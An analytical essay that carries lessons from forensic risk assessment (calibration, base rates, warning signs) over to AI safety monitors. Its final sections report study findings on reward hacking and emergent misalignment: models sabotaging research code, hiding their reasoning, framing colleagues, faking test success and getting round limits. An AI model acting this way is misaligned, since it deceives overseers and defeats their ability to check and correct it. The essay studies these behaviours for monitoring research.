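People found not criminally responsible generally reoffend less than people leaving prison. Wirove and colleagues suggest that careful discharge decisions and good supervision may partly explain this. Staff may therefore have prevented some violence, but prevented violence does not appear in the records.

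### Why the Brier score flatters when events are rare

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. When events are rare, almost any forecaster who says "very unlikely" scores close to zero.

Suppose one transcript in 1,000 contains an escalation, and a monitor gives every transcript a probability of 0.1%. Its Brier score is

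0.001 × (1 − 0.001)² + 0.999 × 0.001² ≈ 0.001

This looks superb, although the monitor cannot distinguish between transcripts. A useful monitor might read a million transcripts, 1,000 of which contain an escalation. It gives a probability of 20% to 4,000 transcripts, 800 of which contain an escalation, and 0.02% to the rest. An overconfident version picks out the same 4,000 transcripts but gives them 40%.

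| Monitor | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always says 0% | 0.001000 |
| Always says 0.1% | 0.000999 |
| Useful and calibrated | 0.000840 |
| Useful but overconfident | 0.001000 |

Doubling the probability for the flagged transcripts is easy to miss, but it cancels the useful monitor's entire gain over a constant forecast.

Expected calibration error, another common measure, has a similar weakness. It sorts forecasts into bands by stated probability, finds the gap between the average forecast and the observed rate in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of forecasts. The overconfident monitor is wrong by 20 percentage points on 0.4% of transcripts, so its expected calibration error is only about 0.08 percentage points. The monitor that always says 0.1% has an error of zero.

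A developer should therefore compare the monitor's Brier score with the score of a constant forecast at the base rate. The useful monitor scores 16% lower than the constant forecast, while the overconfident monitor scores no lower. The developer should also report calibration on flagged transcripts separately, because an average over all traffic hides it, and give the number of cases in each band.

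The logarithmic score separates small probabilities better than the Brier score does. It penalises a forecaster by −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If an escalation occurs, a monitor that gave it a chance of 1 in 1,000 gets a penalty of 6.9, and one that gave it 1 in a million gets 13.8. Their Brier penalties would be almost the same, at 0.998 and 0.999998. However, if a monitor gives a probability of zero to even one escalation that occurs, its average logarithmic penalty becomes infinite.

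### How many true cases a calibration test needs

The precision of a calibration test depends mainly on the number of true cases, however many harmless ones there are. Wirove and colleagues divide the expected number of reoffenders by the observed number, which gives about 4.6 in Alberta. To get a 95% interval, they multiply and divide this ratio by

e^(1.96/√*O*)

where *O* is the observed number of true cases. The table applies the formula to a monitor and adds the number of transcripts needed if one in 100,000 contains an escalation.

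| True cases | Ratio uncertain by a factor of | Transcripts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 500,000 |
| 22 | 1.5 | 2.2 million |
| 100 | 1.2 | 10 million |
| 400 | 1.1 | 40 million |

About 100 true cases are enough to check the overall level of the probabilities to within roughly 20%. A calibration plot needs many more, because each point has its own uncertainty. In the lowest Alberta band, for example, the norms predicted seven reoffenders and there was one, so the interval for the ratio of predicted to observed reoffenders runs from about 1 to 50.

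A small sample can still be enough to reveal a large error. Five of the 27 people in the top band reoffended, which gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 37%. That range is wide, but it clearly excludes the 80% reoffending rate in the norms.

Checking a high probability also requires reading far fewer transcripts than checking a low one. If a monitor gives a group of transcripts a 20% chance of escalation, a developer who reads 100 of them should find about 20 escalations, enough to put the true rate between about 13% and 29%. The developer would have to read about 100,000 transcripts to find 20 escalations if the stated probability were 0.02%.

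### Correcting for a changed base rate

Developers often train a monitor on data in which half the transcripts are bad, because a natural sample would contain too few bad ones to learn from. The monitor's probabilities are then far too high for ordinary traffic, but a simple correction may fix them.

The correction uses odds, which are *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*. A probability of 0.8 has odds of 4, because the event is four times as likely to happen as not. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

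odds after seeing the evidence = base odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often such evidence appears in true cases than in harmless ones. If only the base rate changes, the likelihood ratio stays the same, so

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

When half the training data are positive, the base odds are 1, and a score of 0.8 means odds of 4. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the base odds are 1/999, so the same score means odds of 4/999, or a probability of about 0.4%.

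| Score from balanced training data | At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 | At a base rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 0.8 | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 1% |

The correction allows the proportion of true cases to differ between training and use, but it assumes that true and harmless cases each look the same in both. It also assumes that the original scores were calibrated on data like the training data.

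The assumption that harmless transcripts score the same in real traffic as in training can easily fail. Suppose 8% of the bad training transcripts and 2% of the harmless ones score about 0.8, a likelihood ratio of 4. Real traffic might include so many approved maintenance jobs that delete files or change permissions that 8% of harmless transcripts also get this score. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the correct probability is the base rate of 0.1%, not 0.4%. The 8% figure for bad transcripts may also be too high if those transcripts are synthetic and real escalations are subtler.

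The correction also needs the new base rate. For rare events, overestimating the base rate tenfold makes the corrected probability nearly ten times too high.

### The forensic record

Researchers who study violence have seldom checked whether predicted probabilities match how often violence occurs. Of the 50 studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed, only one reported calibration, for a tool called FoVOx, and most gave the AUC as their only measure of discrimination.

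The evidence gives little reason to assume that a probability estimated in one place will hold in another. Connors and Large (2023), in *Calibrating violence risk assessments for uncertainty*, report that the yearly rate of violence among people rated high risk ranged from 0% to 100% across studies. Small studies may account for the extremes, since one violent patient in a group of two gives a rate of 50%, but *high risk* clearly does not correspond to a fixed rate. *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk* found higher rates where violence was more common in the population, and concluded that the evidence does not support using predetermined probabilities without local base rates.

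Static-99R, the revised version of the ten-item tool for sexual offences, has more evidence behind it. Its developers publish two tables of reoffending rates in the *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021). One comes from routine samples of people in correctional systems, and the other from groups with higher risk and needs. The same score can correspond to very different rates in the two tables. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how many times higher the odds of reoffending are in the higher-risk groups.

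| Static-99R score | Five-year rate, routine samples | Five-year rate, high-risk group | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 7.2% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 11.3% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 12.8% | 21.2% | 1.8 |
| 8 | 31.0% | 36.3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 48.7% | 48.4% | 1.0 |

An assessor's choice between the tables can more than double the stated risk, which brings expert opinion back into a procedure that is supposed to be mechanical.

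The odds correction would not turn one table into the other. If the groups differed only in their base rates, the multiplier in the last column would be the same in every row, but it falls from 3.4 to 1. The score therefore separates people less sharply in the high-risk group. One plausible reason is that officials had already selected these people for features the score does not record, which would raise the risk most among those with low scores.

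Routine samples differ from one another more simply, mainly in their overall reoffending rates. *Absolute Recidivism Rates Predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R Sex Offender Risk Assessment*, a meta-analysis, found that reoffending rates for the same score varied between samples, while the ranking was consistent. *Can evaluators be confident in the relative risk differences* found a similar pattern in 12 routine samples with 7,224 people. The base rates differed significantly, but the effect of each extra point varied no more than expected by chance. In such samples, adjusting the overall predicted rate for local conditions could be enough.

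Helmus and colleagues point out that relative risk is often enough to decide who should get treatment or closer supervision first. Likewise, a developer with time to review 200 transcripts a week can take the 200 with the highest scores. The developer needs probabilities when deciding whether the chance of harm justifies an interruption.

### Margins of error for one person

Some psychologists have argued that even a well-estimated rate is useless for an individual. In 2007, Hart, Michie and Cooke claimed that the margins of error for one person were so wide that actuarial results were "virtually meaningless". Their argument rested on Wilson's formula, a standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a proportion. If a share *r* of *n* people reoffended, the limits are

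(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

In the fifth band of the original VRAG, 41 of 116 men (35%) reoffended. The formula gives an interval of 27% to 44% for the group. Hart and colleagues then set the sample size *n* to 1, kept the rate *r* at 35%, and presented the resulting interval of 3% to 91% as the range for an individual's risk.

Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, replied that this substitution makes no sense because the 35% came from 116 people. They also asked what individual risk could mean if all anyone knows about a man is his group. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, returned to the question of how precisely the instruments estimate an individual's risk, given that courts use them for life-and-death decisions.

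*A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, by the statisticians Imrey and Dawid (2015), gives the fullest answer. A sample of one man cannot have a 35% reoffending rate, because he either reoffends or doesn't, so the calculation assumes a result nobody could observe. The formula also relies on an approximation that fails for very small samples. If the true risk is 20%, the 95% interval calculated from one man includes it only 80% of the time. Finally, the formula estimates the group's rate whatever the value of *n*.

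Their deeper point is that data with one outcome per person cannot show how risk varies within a group. Suppose everyone in one population has a 60% chance of reoffending, while in another 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the rest are certain not to. If two people are drawn at random from either population, the chance that both reoffend is 0.36, that exactly one does is 0.48, and that neither does is 0.16. The probabilities are also the same for larger samples, so no amount of such data can distinguish the two populations.

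Repeated observations of the same case could test a stated probability of escalation. Doctors can estimate one patient's risk of migraine by counting attacks over many months, but nobody can release the same prisoner 100 times from the same starting point and count how often they reoffend. A developer can come closer with an AI agent by restarting a session many times from the same point in a sandbox and counting how often the agent escalates. This would measure the risk of that session, as long as the agent behaved in the sandbox as it would in real use.

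For most decisions, the group's rate is enough. Mossman and Sellke consider a policy of confining people whose estimated risk is above a threshold. If the threshold lies outside the group's interval, more data would probably not change the decision. If it lies inside, the estimate might put the group on the wrong side of it, but going by the estimate is still sensible.

The objection about individual margins of error therefore fails, but several related criticisms still hold. Small samples give imprecise rates even for groups. Hart and Cooke later built a tool from data on 90 men, 16 of whom had reoffended or come under new investigation, and Imrey and Dawid agree that tools based on so few people can be unreliable. They also accept that intervals are too narrow when researchers calculate them from the data they used to build the tool, that rates may not transfer to other communities, and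 that scores can become outdated. Different tools may also put the same person in different categories, with no objective reason to prefer one. All of these criticisms also apply to a monitor's probabilities. Even when a probability of 35% is correct, it remains unknown whether a particular man or agent will do harm.

### Overconfidence in experts

Experts can become more confident as they learn more about a case without becoming more accurate. In a 1965 experiment, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, eight of them clinical psychologists, a real man's life story in four instalments. After each one, they answered the same 25 questions about him and estimated their chance of being right. Each question had five options, so guessing would have given 20% accuracy. The judges' average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%.

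Structured judgment asks the assessor to write an explanation of the case before rating the risk. Imrey and Dawid suggest that people tend to read stories into data, and that this may help explain why statistical predictions usually match or beat those of experts. A persuasive explanation could raise an assessor's confidence, as extra instalments of the case did for Oskamp's judges.

Overconfidence is harder to measure in violence assessments, because a rating of "high" is not a numerical probability that can be compared with the outcome. Connors and Large note that clinicians often disregard base rates, partly because vivid details attract more attention and partly because few services know their own rates.

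### Overconfidence in LLM judges

LLM judges can state their confidence as a number, which makes their overconfidence easier to measure. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. Each model chose the better answer and gave its confidence from 0 to 100.

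| Judge | Correct choices | Expected calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 12 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 74% | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 74 |

GPT-4o was no more accurate than chance, yet it stated high confidence in most of its wrong answers. Mistral-Nemo did much worse than chance, so it may have systematically favoured wrong answers, and its average confidence could have been as high as 95%. The more accurate models were generally better calibrated, but even Qwen3's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 12 percentage points on average.

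Tian and colleagues also measured confidence without asking the model to state it. They asked a model each question ten times, with some randomness in its answers, and counted how often it made the same choice. For Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy stayed at 64%, but the calibration error rose from 18 points to 35. The model tended to repeat its wrong answers, so its consistency was a poor indicator of whether it was right. If a developer runs a monitor ten times and gets ten identical verdicts, that agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the verdict is correct than it may seem.

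These are older models, and newer ones may be better calibrated. The task is also easier in one respect than monitoring, since exactly one answer in each pair is correct, while escalations may occur only once in the 100,000 transcripts a monitor reads. The study is good evidence that stated confidence needs checking, but its error figures can't be applied to a monitor.

### Remedies when true cases are few

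Recalibration keeps a monitor's ranking and changes the probabilities attached to its scores. Wirove and colleagues fitted a new curve to their Alberta data:

log odds of violence within five years = −2.856 + 0.040 × score

This curve gives a man with a score of 32, about the average in the top band, a probability of 17%, whereas the norms give 80%. The AUC stays the same because a higher score still means a higher risk. But the curve is based on 22 violent people and has been checked only against the data used to fit it, so it needs testing on other people.

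With fewer cases, a developer should adjust fewer numbers. The simplest method multiplies all the odds by one constant so that the expected total matches the observed total. Temperature scaling instead divides the log odds by one constant. A constant of 2 reduces overconfidence by turning a probability of 99% into 91%. Tian and colleagues say temperature scaling is less effective for large models. Neither method can fix a score that separates cases less sharply in a new setting, as Static-99R does in the high-risk group.

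Outcome feedback works well when outcomes are common and arrive quickly, as they did in Lin and colleagues' experiment on predicting reoffending. A monitor's reviewer would learn much more slowly. If 1 in 1,000 transcripts escalated, a reviewer who learned the outcomes of 1,000 random transcripts would have a 37% chance of seeing no escalation. Those outcomes could correct a belief that a tenth of transcripts are dangerous, but they couldn't show whether transcripts rated at 1% are riskier than those rated at 0.1%. Feedback on flagged transcripts is more informative, unless someone halted the agent before the outcome was clear.

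Averaging several judges can reduce errors that differ between them, and it can be done without any true cases. On JudgeBench, a majority vote by Tian and colleagues' models was right 80% of the time, with a calibration error of 11 points, slightly better than Qwen3 alone. They also tested a "fuser", a language model that reads the other judges' verdicts and reasons before making its own decision. With Qwen3 as the fuser, accuracy rose to 86% and the calibration error fell to 6 points. Qwen3 disagreed with the majority in 46 cases and was right in 34 of them. With GPT-4o as the fuser, accuracy fell to 50%, because it disagreed with the majority in 118 cases and was right in only six. A developer would need cases with known outcomes to find out whether its own fuser improves on the majority vote.

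Averaging judges' estimates helps less when their errors are correlated. If the errors of *k* judges have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k* times that of one judge. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges reduce the variance by only 45%, and no number of judges could reduce it by more than half. Averaging also does not reduce a bias that all the judges share.

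Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, found such a bias when they compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human raters. On one measure of safety around irreversible actions, a human rater gave a set of telecom conversations an average score of 0.98, while the scores from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 work out to about 0.18 and 0.16. Averaging the two models' scores would give 0.17, and their close agreement would make that figure look reliable. The gap between the human and the models was much smaller for retail conversations. The study, by researchers at a software vendor, did not test stated confidence, but it shows that agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right.

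A monitor can also state a range. If two of 40 similar transcripts led to an escalation, it is more honest to report "between 1% and 17%" than "5%". If none of the 40 did, the rule of three gives "below 7.5%". Such ranges can be used even with very few cases, but they cover only sampling error and assume that the next transcript resembles the earlier ones. If the threshold for action falls inside the range, the range doesn't settle what to do. Mossman and Sellke would use the single best estimate in that case.

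Abstaining means passing doubtful cases to someone else, usually a human reviewer. Tian and colleagues suggest that a pipeline could accept confident verdicts automatically and send the rest to people. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. An overconfident model would seldom abstain, and its most serious mistakes would go through without review. A developer can check for overconfidence without waiting for many escalations, by having people read a random sample of the confident verdicts. A modest sample is enough for verdicts of "escalation", but because escalations are rare, even thousands of correct "harmless" verdicts would be weak evidence of how often the model confidently misses one.

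## Do small violations warn of serious ones?

Small violations warn of serious ones only if they are more common before serious violations than at other times. Research on terrorists and industrial accidents shows how easily people assume this without checking. No AI developer seems to have published data that would settle the question for deployed agents.

### Risk factors, warning behaviours and causes

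A risk factor is a characteristic associated with a higher chance of an outcome. *PROTOCOL* (Hassan, Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues, 2022), the plan for a review of tools that assess violent radicalisation, sorts risk factors by how quickly they change. Static factors, such as a criminal record, cannot change. Stable factors last for months or years, while acute factors can change within hours and may show when the danger is greatest.

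A warning behaviour is something a person does that suggests the danger is growing, such as buying a weapon. A cause is something whose removal would make the outcome less likely. A falling barometer signals a storm but doesn't cause it, so holding the needle in place would not prevent the storm.

One fact can belong to more than one category. Suppose an agent looks for a way to switch off a company's backups, then deletes the company's records. The search is a warning behaviour. The agent's administrator access is both a risk factor and a cause, because the agent could not have deleted the records without it. If the developer trains the agent to stop looking for ways to switch off backups, but whatever led it to delete the records remains, the agent could delete records again and the developer would not get this warning first.

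### Eight warning behaviours

Threat assessment is the work of deciding whether a particular person is moving towards an attack. The forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy and colleagues proposed a typology of eight warning behaviours in 2012. Guldimann and Meloy (2020), in *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*, define them roughly as follows:

| Warning behaviour | What the person does |
|---|---|
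| Pathway | Researches, plans, prepares or carries out an attack |
| Fixation | Becomes more and more preoccupied with a person or cause, while work and social life deteriorate |
| Identification | Sees himself as a warrior, the agent of a cause or the successor of earlier attackers |
| Novel aggression | Commits a first act of violence unrelated to the planned attack, often as a test of his own ability |
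| Energy burst | Does more, or more varied, things related to the target, usually shortly before the attack |
| Leakage | Tells a third party that he intends to attack |
| Last resort | Shows desperation and a belief that he must act violently and soon |
| Directly communicated threat | Threatens the target or the police beforehand |

The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18) combines these eight warning behaviours with ten longer-term characteristics, including a personal grievance, an ideology that justifies violence, a failed career and mental disorder. It is a form of structured professional judgment. The assessor marks each item as present or absent, and there is no cut-off score.

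TRAP-18 comes with a rule of thumb, which Guldimann and Meloy compare to the difference between a storm watch and a storm warning. If someone has only longer-term characteristics, the case needs regular monitoring. A single warning behaviour is enough for active management, such as interviewing the person and his family. They add that a grievance, an ideology and hardening views may together justify active management even without a warning behaviour.

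Flagging anyone who shows at least one of eight signs can produce many false alarms. If each sign appeared independently in 5% of harmless people under investigation, about 34% of them (1 − 0.95⁸) would show at least one.

Direct threats, the most obvious sign on the list, have turned out to be one of the least useful for identifying lone attackers, who seldom threaten their targets directly. They are more likely to tell someone else what they intend to do. Guldimann and Meloy still advise taking every direct threat seriously, but warn against treating the absence of one as evidence that there is no danger.

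### Why studying attackers is not enough

Much of the early research on TRAP-18 covered only people who had attacked or planned to attack. In one study of 22 European terrorists, most showed 13 of the 18 indicators. Another study covered 111 lone actors in Europe and the United States, and at least 77% showed each of four warning behaviours: pathway, fixation, identification and leakage.

Such figures give a sign's sensitivity but not its false-alarm rate, and the likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. Suppose 80% of attackers show a sign, and one in 1,000 people who come to police attention will attack.

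| Harmless people who show the sign | Likelihood ratio | Chance that someone with the sign will attack |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 40% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 8% | 10 | 1% |
| 0.8% | 100 | 9% |

The study of attackers would be identical in all four rows, even though the sign is worthless in the first and raises the probability of an attack to about 90 times the base rate in the last.

The answer also depends on which harmless people the researchers choose for comparison. Preoccupation with a political cause may be rare in the general public but very common among people the police already suspect. A sign with a high likelihood ratio against the first group could have a ratio close to 1 against the second, which is the group assessors use it on.

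Later studies included comparison groups. One compared 30 violent members of the American anti-government "sovereign citizen" movement with 28 who had committed only non-violent crimes. The total TRAP-18 score classified 76% of them correctly, while labelling everyone violent would have been correct for 52%. If the score was equally accurate for both groups, its likelihood ratio was about 0.76 / 0.24, or 3.2. Being classified as violent would then raise a person's risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in 1,000.

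Another study compared 33 attackers with 23 people of national security concern whose cases the authorities had managed successfully. Half of the indicators differed significantly between the groups. However, some of the 23 might have attacked if nobody had intervened.

A sign can also be more common in foiled plots because it led to their discovery. Among the 111 lone actors, investigators found pathway behaviour in 93% of those whose plots failed and 72% of those who carried out their attacks. Someone trying to identify the most dangerous plotters could wrongly conclude from this that those who showed pathway behaviour were less dangerous.

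Warning signs can also come too late to act on. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* examines the case of Robert Bowers, who attacked a synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018. His only leakage was a post about a minute before the attack. Leakage counts as present on the checklist, but nobody could have used that post to stop him. He had also posted less in the preceding week and nothing the day before, so a monitor looking for a surge in online activity would have found a decline.

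### What the reviews conclude about radicalisation tools

Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, searched 10,859 records and found 20 studies of six tools. Five of the tools, including TRAP-18, use structured professional judgment, and one is actuarial. All 20 studies assessed people after it was known whether they had become violent.

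The pooled correlation between TRAP-18 and violent outcomes was 0.62 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.77), and results varied widely between studies. With two groups of equal size and bell-shaped scores, that correlation is equivalent to an AUC of about 0.87, far above the 0.69 that independent studies found for the HCR-20 and the VRAG. The difference is more likely to come from hindsight than from a better checklist. Most of the studies relied on public sources such as news reports, and journalists investigate known attackers much more thoroughly than other people. An assessor who knows how the case ended may also read a vague remark as leakage.

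Assessors agreed well in research settings, with kappas between 0.76 and 0.93. Agreement was lower in one of the two studies of ordinary practice, where kappas ranged from 0.47 to 0.80.

Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues do not recommend any tool over the others, and they advise against basing important security decisions on a tool alone. They still consider the tools useful as checklists of what to look into. Many experts prefer structured judgment in this field because there are too few attacks to build an actuarial table, but the experts' judgments are untested for the same reason.

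### Heinrich's ratio

Safety engineers have made a similar claim about accidents for almost a century. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Many managers took this to mean that preventing minor accidents would reduce major ones in the same proportion.

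A stable ratio would not justify that conclusion. Suppose a chemical plant has 600 minor injuries and four deaths over several years, a ratio of 150 to 1. Its managers then run a campaign about footwear and tools, which halves the harm from slips and hand tools but doesn't affect chemical leaks.

| Source of harm | Minor injuries before | Deaths before | Minor injuries after | Expected deaths after |
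|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and hand tools | 590 | 1 | 295 | 0.5 |
| Chemical leaks | 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 600 | 4 | 305 | 3.5 |

Minor injuries fall by 49%, but expected deaths fall by only about 13%, because most deaths have a different cause from most injuries.

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. Company managers were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss work.

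But some smaller incidents before the Texas City disaster did share a mechanism with the explosion, unlike minor injuries such as a sprained ankle. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the same vent system had released flammable material at least eight times in the previous decade.

Minor violations by AI agents are probably a similar mixture. An agent that uses a URL-shortening service to get around a limit might, under the same pressure to finish a task, get around a more important barrier. But in the four serious incidents that Anthropic found, the models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A developer could eliminate the URL trick without addressing that cause, and the total count of violations would fall while a repeat of those incidents remained no less likely.

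### Forecasting from harmless-looking steps

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether people and AI models can predict a wrong act. It contains 1,000 paired action sequences from five areas, including cybersecurity, academia and politics. Both sequences in a pair carry out the same task, but one serves a hidden unethical goal. For example, a university committee might publish its admissions criteria, adjust their weights and discuss which applicants suit which professors, all to favour candidates it has already picked. The person or model sees only the steps before the first openly wrong act and must predict whether one will follow.

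The researchers had the language model GPT-5-mini write the sequences. They then removed giveaway phrases such as "presented as", so that each step would look acceptable on its own.

They scored monitors by F1, which combines sensitivity *s* and positive predictive value *v* in one number:

F1 = 2*sv* / (*s* + *v*)

A perfect monitor has an F1 of 1. Half the sequences end badly, so a monitor that always answers "unethical" has a sensitivity of 1 and a positive predictive value of 0.5, which gives it an F1 of 0.667.

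| Monitor | F1 | F1 with reasoning switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.907 | |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.852 | |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.796 | 0.588 |
| Activation probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 0.774 | |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.727 | 0.627 |
| Always "unethical" | 0.667 | |
| Best of three Qwen3Guard models | 0.261 | |

GPT-5-mini had an advantage because it wrote the test. The Qwen3Guard models are safety filters trained to recognise openly harmful requests and answers. They missed most of the bad sequences, which contained nothing openly harmful.

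The human score is probably too high. It comes from 40 of the 200 cases in each area, and the researchers excluded annotators who scored below 0.3. The remaining annotators agreed with one another only moderately. People should find complete sequences, which include the wrong act, easier, but the reported human scores in a separate check of these averaged only 0.83. The two scores may not use the same measure.

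Some monitors did much worse when they saw only the first 40% of the steps before the wrong act. Gemma3-27B's average F1 fell to 0.26 and the probe's to 0.04, while GPT-5-mini still scored 0.82. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.61 to 0.79 with less information, which is hard to explain and may be a quirk of the test.

All four sizes of Qwen3 did worse on average when they reasoned before answering. When another model classified the reasoning in missed cases, the most common faults were trusting steps that followed a formal procedure and judging each step separately without noticing the pattern. But when the researchers repeatedly asked the Qwen3 models whether the next step would be malicious, reasoning brought the share of "malicious" answers closer to human ratings of the risk.

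The researchers also calculated how the monitors would perform if only 8% of sequences ended badly. They counted a monitor as useful if it caught at least 75% of the bad sequences and at least 70% of its flags were correct.

| Monitor | Bad sequences missed | Flags that are right at an 8% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 14% | 35% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27% | 89% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 52% | 88% |
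| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 45% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62% | 90% |

None of the models met both conditions overall, although Qwen3-30B came close and GPT-5.4 met both in the academic cases. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B flagged fewer cases and missed more true ones, but its flags were much more reliable. Qwen3-30B also missed more true cases with reasoning, and its flags became no more reliable.

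An 8% base rate is generous. It estimates how often people send malicious requests to chatbots, and the researchers acknowledge that agents may misbehave at a different rate. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms, but the test included at most 1,000 harmless sequences, so its false-alarm rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, if one sequence in 100,000 ended badly, fewer than one in 400 of GPT-5.4's flags would be correct.

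*PreAct-Bench* tests whether a monitor can recognise preparation for a violation when it is there. The models relied heavily on single steps that looked suspicious, and did worse on sequences whose individual steps looked more innocent. The benchmark cannot show how often small violations lead to serious ones, because its cases are synthetic. The researchers gave every bad sequence a hidden objective, and the earlier steps are not violations. The sequences also have only five to ten steps, while a real agent may take hundreds.

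### When one fault brings others

Some of the best evidence that small faults and serious ones go together comes from training experiments. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. A version trained on secure code did not behave this way.

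The size of the effect depends on which questions are asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because they produced interesting behaviour, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect in GPT-4o again, using 240 new prompts. But only two of 12 open models, the largest instruction-trained ones in the study, showed it in both training runs, and another three showed it in one. When misalignment appeared, the models had on average already learned 93% of the coding task, so stopping training early could usually prevent it.

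Other studies found stronger effects with other models or training data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code made all four tested models less aligned, including the newer Qwen3.5, though it measured alignment with Betley's eight selected questions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

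The wider fault may also appear only in certain settings. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a user's complaint of boredom mentioned a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. A developer who tested only the ordinary questions would have concluded that the fault had not spread.

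### From cheating to sabotage

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of what happens when a model learns to reward hack in training. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program exit before the tests can fail. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks and then trained it by trial and error on real coding tasks from Claude's development, some of which allowed cheating.

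The model's scores worsened on every test of misalignment at about the point when it learned to cheat. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* gives figures for two behaviours that the model had not been trained to show. When the researchers had it work on the code for their own study, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of cases, in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect. In half of its answers to simple questions such as "What are your goals?", it gave a reassuring reply that hid its reasoning about reward.

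Bad reasoning did not always lead to a bad act, so a monitor that used the reasoning to predict the act would sometimes have been wrong. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* describes a test in which hackers offered to free the model from its restrictions if it built them a way into a system. The model reasoned that refusing might mean losing a chance to escape its safety constraints, but it also considered the risk of getting caught, and it refused.

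After ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, worked better. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

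Others have had mixed results trying to reproduce the study. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Most learned to cheat, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One small model framed an innocent colleague in 65% of trials in one run and 39% in another, though the runs differed only in their random starting point. Both runs scored 10% or less on each of the other misalignment tests.

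Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found that learning to cheat had almost no wider effect. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a more varied set of tasks, without telling them about any tricks beforehand. Both learned to cheat often, and GPT-OSS-120B replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. Yet on the six misalignment tests from Anthropic's study, both scored about the same as before, close to zero. Both did become misaligned when the researchers trained them directly on bad examples, so the models are not immune.

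The clearest support for Anthropic's result is an experiment by Jose and Stastny (2026) in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. Misalignment rose when the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. With an inoculation prompt, the model cheated just as much, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never cheated.

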